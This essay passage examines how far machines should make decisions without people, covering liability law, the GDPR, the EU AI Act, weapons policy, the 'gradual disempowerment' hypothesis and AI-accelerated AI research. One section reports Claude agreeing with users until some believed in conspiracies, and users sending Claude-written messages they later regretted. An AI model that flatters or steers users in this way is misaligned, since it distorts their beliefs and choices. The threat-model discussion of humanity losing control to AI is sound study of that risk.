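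On their account, users also have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy. Bloom's pretrial ruling contains a similar idea. Stempel reported that she let part of the claim about inadequate warnings proceed because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

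Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control in this sense, which is why a court can convict them.

### Why laws draw sharp lines

More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict, and lawyers are still arguing about what Tesla should have built in 2019. This is partly because product liability law relies on standards, such as the requirement that a design be reasonably safe. Courts work out what a standard requires after something has happened, while a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, sets the requirement in advance.

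Louis Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, compared rules with standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the problem and choose the content beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because people who want to obey them have to guess what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it. The better choice therefore depends mostly on how often the question comes up.

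Suppose a rule about driver-monitoring cameras costs 1,000,000 euros to develop and a general standard costs 100,000. Each case costs 2,000 euros in legal advice and court time under the standard and 200 under the rule. The rule saves 1,800 euros a case, so it recovers its extra development cost after 500 cases. Rules also produce mistakes near the line. With a limit of 50 km/h, for example, a car can be dangerous at 49 and safe at 51. If those mistakes add 300 euros of harm per case, the rule needs 600 cases to break even. Machines make the same kind of decision thousands of times a day, which favours rules. But machines also change quickly, and rewriting the rules each time costs money.

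The Chamber of Commerce complains that Tesla faces unpredictable liability, which is as much an argument for a clear rule on cameras as for overturning the verdict. Such a rule would have helped both sides, because Tesla would have known which cameras to install and its customers would have had them.

A rule can also keep programs from gradually gaining more authority. An insurer that lets a program refuse claims of up to 100 euros will find it hard to explain why the program shouldn't refuse one for 110, and next year one for 120. Each increase looks small if people compare it only with the previous one. A rule that bars programs from refusing claims at all prevents the first step, but it means a person has to handle some refusals that the program would have got right.

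A legal limit on machine decisions is only as firm as the procedure for changing it, and people can sometimes get around it. If a law forbids machines from making decisions alone, a company may be able to comply by paying someone to click "confirm".

### What different laws require of a person

Laws that keep people involved ask for very different things.

| Law or policy | What a person has to do | What the machine may do without that person |
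|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Reconsider an automated decision if the person affected asks | Make the first decision, where the law permits it |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Produce results, often without approval of each one |
| SB 1120 (California) | Make every decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Approve care |
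| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Select and attack targets, within limits that people have set |
| US–Chinese statement of 2024 | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Give warnings and advice |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

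In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which had supplied a poor score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The ruling narrowed an apparent loophole in the rule, which covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

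In effect, the court considered who had real authority over the decision, not just formal authority, and this closed a responsibility gap. However, it set a standard without a figure for how often a lender may disagree with the score before it stops drawing strongly on it. Asking the bank's staff wouldn't settle the matter, because many of the experts in Anthropic's trial followed the agent more closely than they realised.

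Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

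None of these obligations applies yet. Changes to the Act in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Medsker and Virmani see the delay and the EU's withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law as a retreat. Victims still have some protection under the EU's revised product liability rules, which explicitly cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

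California's SB 1120, a narrower and stricter law, has since January 2025 forbidden health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still approve care. Like the insulin pump that could only withhold insulin, it may act alone only where a mistake is likely to do less harm. A mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can do the patient much greater harm.

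The details about history and circumstances matter because a law that required only that a human make the decision might allow doctors to sign off on a computer's refusals with little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account of its process.

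### Force and nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before use.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control doesn't depend on being close to an event, so they disagree with critics who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. A commander who understands a weapon and uses it only where it works well may have real control from a distance. But they doubt that commanders can do this at present. Before each use, a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy,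 the likely presence of civilians, the chance that an enemy could tamper with the software and whether the staff could shut it down in time. A standard such as "appropriate" leaves all of these assessments to the commander's judgment.

The clearest commitment covers the gravest decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep that decision under human control. There is little to lose from a flat prohibition here, because a single mistake could kill millions and no record of successful decisions could justify handing this one to a machine. But the statement isn't a treaty, has no means of verification, and covers only the decision itself. If a president receives a program's warning that missiles will land in ten minutes, that warning may largely determine the choice, even though the president keeps the formal authority.

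### Laws that give machines more room

The EU's GDPR forbids serious decisions made by machine alone unless an exception applies. Britain kept that rule when it left the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. An organisation must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

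This changes the default from consent beforehand to something closer to objection afterwards, which puts the burden on people who have just received bad news. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a program has to know about the right to object, believe it is worth using and find the time to use it. The act does cover cases where a person only clicks "confirm", since it counts a decision as solely automated unless a human had *meaningful* involvement.

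In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions, without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its rules for the trial. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones, including those with a high potential for abuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system works alone.

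That is a sensible way to start, and a renewal is a relatively easy case because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But 250 renewals aren't many. If doctors found no errors in them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb the Riyadh researchers used. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be 1,200 errors. Whether that many is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, and on how many patients now go without their drugs because they can't get an appointment. Doctronic has also taken out malpractice insurance for the system, so an injured patient would at least know whom to sue.

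### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks many laws of this kind do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that tell people to supervise the programs governments use. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, for the reasons described in the research on complacency. He also argues that because the policies promise a human safeguard, they make it easier for an agency to adopt a program it couldn't otherwise defend. When the program fails, the agency and the seller can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake, so on this view the law itself creates Elish's moral crumple zone.

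Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants as fraudsters. The plan would probably cause an outcry if nobody reviewed the flags. Adding a reviewer makes it sound responsible, even if the reviewer catches only one error in five and the office still wrongly accuses 8% of honest claimants.

One reply is that human reviewers are there to do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other roles, including slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision and treating the people affected with dignity. A claimant can also tell an official that the program has confused her with her sister, and the official can take that into account. This argument supports the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR better than it supports general oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because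 the claimant tells the official where to look.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that a weak safeguard is better than none. If parliament repeals the duty to supervise, the welfare office may keep the program and dismiss the reviewer. Green would answer that the office might never have bought the program without the promise of review. Who is right will vary by case, and nobody seems to have measured how often oversight rules lead agencies to adopt programs they would otherwise have rejected.

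Green would keep oversight but make agencies show, before they adopt a program, that it suits the decision and that tests support the kind of supervision they propose. The public could then examine the case and reject it. This seems better than only requiring a human reviewer, and it would have caught the problem at the welfare office, whose reviewer would have failed such a test. It would also be slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for programs that many people can't avoid.

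### A British call for lasting control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon begin improving itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

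The compact would probably consist of standards rather than rules, despite the word "always". G20 agreements are normally political commitments that no court can enforce, so the compact would bind states mainly through the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Disclosure and independent checks could still be useful, because other governments can see whether a state has published its incidents or let inspectors in, though they would find it much harder to tell whether its humans are in control. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

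A British lender may let a program refuse a loan with no person involved until the applicant complains. That fits Burnham's call if "control" means that people can review what the program does and take back its authority, as Kuflik proposed. If it means that a person takes responsibility for every serious decision, his government would first have to repeal part of the 2025 act.

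## Can many acceptable handovers add up to a loss of control?

A country could consider its decisions one at a time, as Britain has done with loans and Utah with prescriptions, judge each one well, and still end up with an arrangement nobody would have chosen. Like the insurer that raises its program's limit a little each year, it would compare each step only with the last and could miss a harm that builds up slowly.

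### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he can compare all the settings, after which he has to go back to the one he was on and decide whether to move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

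Moving up looks like the better choice every week, because he gets the money and feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in agony. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) notes that at the top setting he would pay any amount to be rid of the device.

This resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, except that no false belief is to blame. The self-torturer really does prefer each setting to the one below it, and setting 0 to setting 1,000. Because his preferences form a circle, he can't rank the settings from best to worst, and if he follows his preferences one pair at a time, he ends up at a setting he finds unbearable. Quinn thought that "most of us are like him in one way or another." For example, one more bite of food is pleasant and won't make anyone look fatter, but many bites will.

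The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports wide agreement that the man should stop at some point, but less agreement about why. Quinn's answer was that he should make a sensible plan and stick to it, even when the next step looks better. Michael Bratman also defends planning, and points out that the man would look back at the end and regret having abandoned his plan. A man who doesn't trust himself could have someone take the dial away, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that each step up can be better than staying put and still, in some cases, not be what the man ought to do.

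Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the man turning the dial needs a fixed stopping point. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second without harm, but has to return to the memo in time to finish it. Many stopping points would do, and no rule has to pick one in advance. This is less helpful when many people share control of the dial, since each can leave the stopping to somebody else.

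### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" how people who each choose sensibly can together bring about a result that none of them wanted (quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016). If the purchases of 100 consumers together change the market, those same 100 people might not have voted for the change. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers make their choices.

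His best-known example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers drove or flew in good weather and took the train mainly in bad weather. They bought too few tickets to keep it running, so the service ended and the town lost its most reliable winter transport. Many travellers might have paid a little each year to keep the train available, but no one offered them that option.

People who can take over from a machine are useful in the same way as that train. If enough customers take slightly cheaper loans from fully automated lenders, there will be no loan officers left when the lending program turns out to have a serious flaw, even though no customer chose to abolish them.

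### When the total turns negative

Suppose a company hands similar decisions to a program one at a time, and each handover saves 10,000 euros a year. Each year the company also has a 10% chance of having to take all the decisions back, perhaps because a court forbids the program or its supplier goes bankrupt. The more decisions the company has handed over, the fewer employees still know the work, so returning each decision to people costs 5,000 euros times the number handed over. With *n* decisions handed over, the expected cost of taking them back is 10% of *n* × 5,000*n*, or 500*n*² euros a year.

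| Decisions handed over | Yearly saving | Expected cost of taking them back | Total | What the latest handover seems to add | What it really adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 37,500 | 7,500 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 15 | 150,000 | 112,500 | 37,500 | 2,500 | −4,500 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 0 | −9,500 |
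| 21 | 210,000 | 220,500 | −10,500 | −500 | −10,500 |

The company should stop at ten handovers. But a manager who carefully weighs the next decision, including the expected cost of reversing it, will still see a gain at each handover from the eleventh to the nineteenth. She overlooks that each handover also makes all the earlier ones more expensive to reverse. By the twentieth, the company has lost everything it gained. A manager who assumes that nothing will ever need to be reversed goes further, and the total turns negative at the twenty-first.

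At 20 handovers, taking one decision back costs 100,000 euros at once and improves the yearly total by 9,500 euros, so it takes more than ten years to pay off. Even if the company discovers that it should never have handed over so many decisions, it may reasonably decide not to take any back.

This result depends on the cost of taking a decision back rising as the company hands over more of them. If that cost stayed at 5,000 euros, each handover would add 9,500 euros and the company would have no reason to stop. Judging handovers case by case is therefore safe when the decisions don't affect one another, but becomes unsafe when one handover makes others harder to refuse or reverse.

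### How one handover prompts the next

Competition makes it hard to stop at ten handovers. In any year when nothing has to be taken back, the careful company saves 100,000 euros, while a rival with 20 handovers saves 200,000. The chance of five such years in a row is 59%, and that may be long enough to put the careful company out of business. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same pressure on any firm that insists on close human oversight while others give it up, and on countries competing for military or economic power.

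The need for speed can then remove the remaining people from decisions, as it has in share trading. If a rival uses a program to change its prices every few seconds, the company has to let a program set its prices too. Purchasing may then have to keep up, and waiting for the purchasing manager's approval becomes the next delay.

The deskilling studies looked at people who had already learned a skill and then stopped using it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that happens before people learn the skill, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Students who expect machines to read X-rays in ten years may choose another specialty. The forecast then leaves hospitals short of radiologists, and they have to buy the machine even if it turns out worse than everyone expected.

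Institutions also reorganise around a machine. If lawyers use AI to write court filings ten times as long as before, judges will need AI to read them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws could become too complex for citizens to deal with without a machine's help, much as many people already need a lawyer. A parliament that wanted to go back would have to rewrite the laws as well as switch off the software.

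These pressures are weak for many private decisions. A diabetic who switches off her automatic insulin pump doesn't fall behind other patients, and she puts no pressure on them to keep theirs. They are much stronger for companies, armies and governments, which can be harmed by falling behind a rival.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is their hypothesis that replacing people with AI step by step could leave humanity without influence over its future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They argue that people influence large institutions deliberately, through votes, strikes and purchases, but also in a way that is easy to overlook. Institutions need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

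About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI does the work, people no longer get that money from wages, and companies may produce for whoever or whatever does the spending.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed it tended to die out with them. Programs that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep a harmful idea going even after it had ruined the communities that believed it. They could also test thousands of variations to find one people can't resist, before anyone has learned to be wary of it.

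States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens. Rentier states can often ignore what most citizens want while paying off the people who could threaten them.

People could lose control through many acceptable handovers even if no machine disobeys. Suppose a school programme costs 10 billion euros and eventually raises wages by 40 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets 12 billion back, so even a finance minister who cares only about the budget will pay for it. If AI does most of the work and the same programme raises wages by only 10 billion, the state gets back 3 billion. An AI adviser asked to balance the budget will correctly recommend cutting the programme. Other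 systems may also be doing what their owners asked, such as raising a company's profits or holding readers' attention. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its instructions isn't enough to keep people in control.

One answer is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have little say. In the other, people can't afford land, energy or food because machines use these more profitably. They think the second could end in human extinction.

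The claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people is plausible, but it is hard to say how much that need matters. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Many states also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. But pensioners vote, and most have children who work, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

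### Reasons to doubt it

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This needs explaining, because advanced AI relies on chip factories, power stations, trained engineers and courts that enforce contracts. If economies and states stopped serving the people who run these, AI progress might stall well before humanity lost its influence. The objection gets weaker as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

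AI could also give people more influence. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have an AI system check her lease and draft a complaint. A voter could ask one which parts of a 600-page bill affect him. AI systems could also represent the views of millions of people in negotiations they have no time to attend. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests. These delegates would help only if they were loyal and people could tell that they were. Wealthy people would probably have better delegates, as they now have better lawyers.

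Handing decisions to machines has often given people more choice. Someone with a route planner can drive confidently through an unfamiliar city, and parents whose child has an automatic insulin pump can sleep through more nights. Counting only the decisions people have handed over leaves out these new choices.

People can take decisions back, too. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades, and the model lowered nearly 40% of teachers' assessments. Students protested, and within four days the government went back to the teachers' grades. As in the company example, how easily a decision can be taken back matters, and this one was still easy to reverse because every school had already sent those grades in.

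### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

The best direct evidence about individuals comes from a study of Anthropic's own product, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for the danger that a person would come to believe something false, let the AI make their moral judgments, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

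| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
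| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it. They said "It wasn't me," according to one summary of these cases. Others became convinced they were the target of a conspiracy after Claude agreed with them.

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. More reassuringly, software development made up about 40% of use and carried little of this risk, so a person can delegate a lot of work to a machine without losing touch with their own values. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about skills when they say that a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered in their sense.

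They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted in a way they regretted. A company that relied on user ratings to find such conversations would therefore miss many of the people who most needed help.

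The study can't show whether small losses add up, because it looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time. Two of its four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they suggest how the two kinds of loss might be connected. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, and the teams win because they are faster, more and more of society's work could reflect values that nobody on them holds.

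### AI's part in AI research

In AI research, one handover can speed up the next, because a better model can take over more of building its successor. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

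On a simple reading of those figures, Anthropic would move at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help, compared with twice that pace with it. Going back to human researchers alone would slow the company by about 40% while its competitors carried on, so the decision to rely on AI has become hard to reverse.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the main reasons for the conclusion.

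Measuring Anthropic researchers' output by the amount of code produced would overstate the gain. Contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to Kwa (2026). But if coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Using economic models, Kwa estimates that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

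METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), takes this to mean that fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away. That extends a trend a long way when its size is so uncertain. The estimate also covers only the pace of research, not who chooses it. A company could double its speed while people still set every goal, but they would have half as long to notice a bad one.

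### Remedies, and which ones people have tried

Periodic review, Kuflik's background oversight, is the remedy people have tried most. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR had raised the question first, which is a good argument for outside review.

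A review of one company or one program can still miss how much control people have handed over in total. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking society-wide measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complex laws have become. These measures would be useful, but they are proposals, and it isn't obvious how to count a "major decision".

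Practice without the machine has a longer history outside AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS. A sailor who relies on GPS may not be disempowered while the signal works, but the navy had to consider losing it. The trouble in the company example came from decisions becoming harder to take back from the machine, and practice helps prevent that.

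With an expiry date, a handover continues only if somebody consents to renew it, rather than continuing until somebody objects. Software engineers already do this on a small scale with access permissions that stop working after an hour or a day. Lawmakers have tried it with powers they give to people, with discouraging results. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Renewal will also be automatic in effect if nobody else can do the job when the date arrives, so people need to keep practicing the job while the machine does it.

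No country seems to have tried a general limit on how much is handed over to machines. The closest example may be in banking, where international rules generally stop a bank from putting more than 25% of its core capital at risk with any one client. Each loan may look safe, but the rule limits the damage if the bank has misjudged the client. A regulator could similarly limit the share of a country's hospitals or payment systems that rely on one AI model. This would be easier than counting decisions, though it wouldn't stop hospitals from handing the same decisions to several models.

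Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue heavily, restricting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will work harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A limit that only one country adopts may also fail as the careful company did, by making that country poorer than its rivals in every year when nothing goes wrong.
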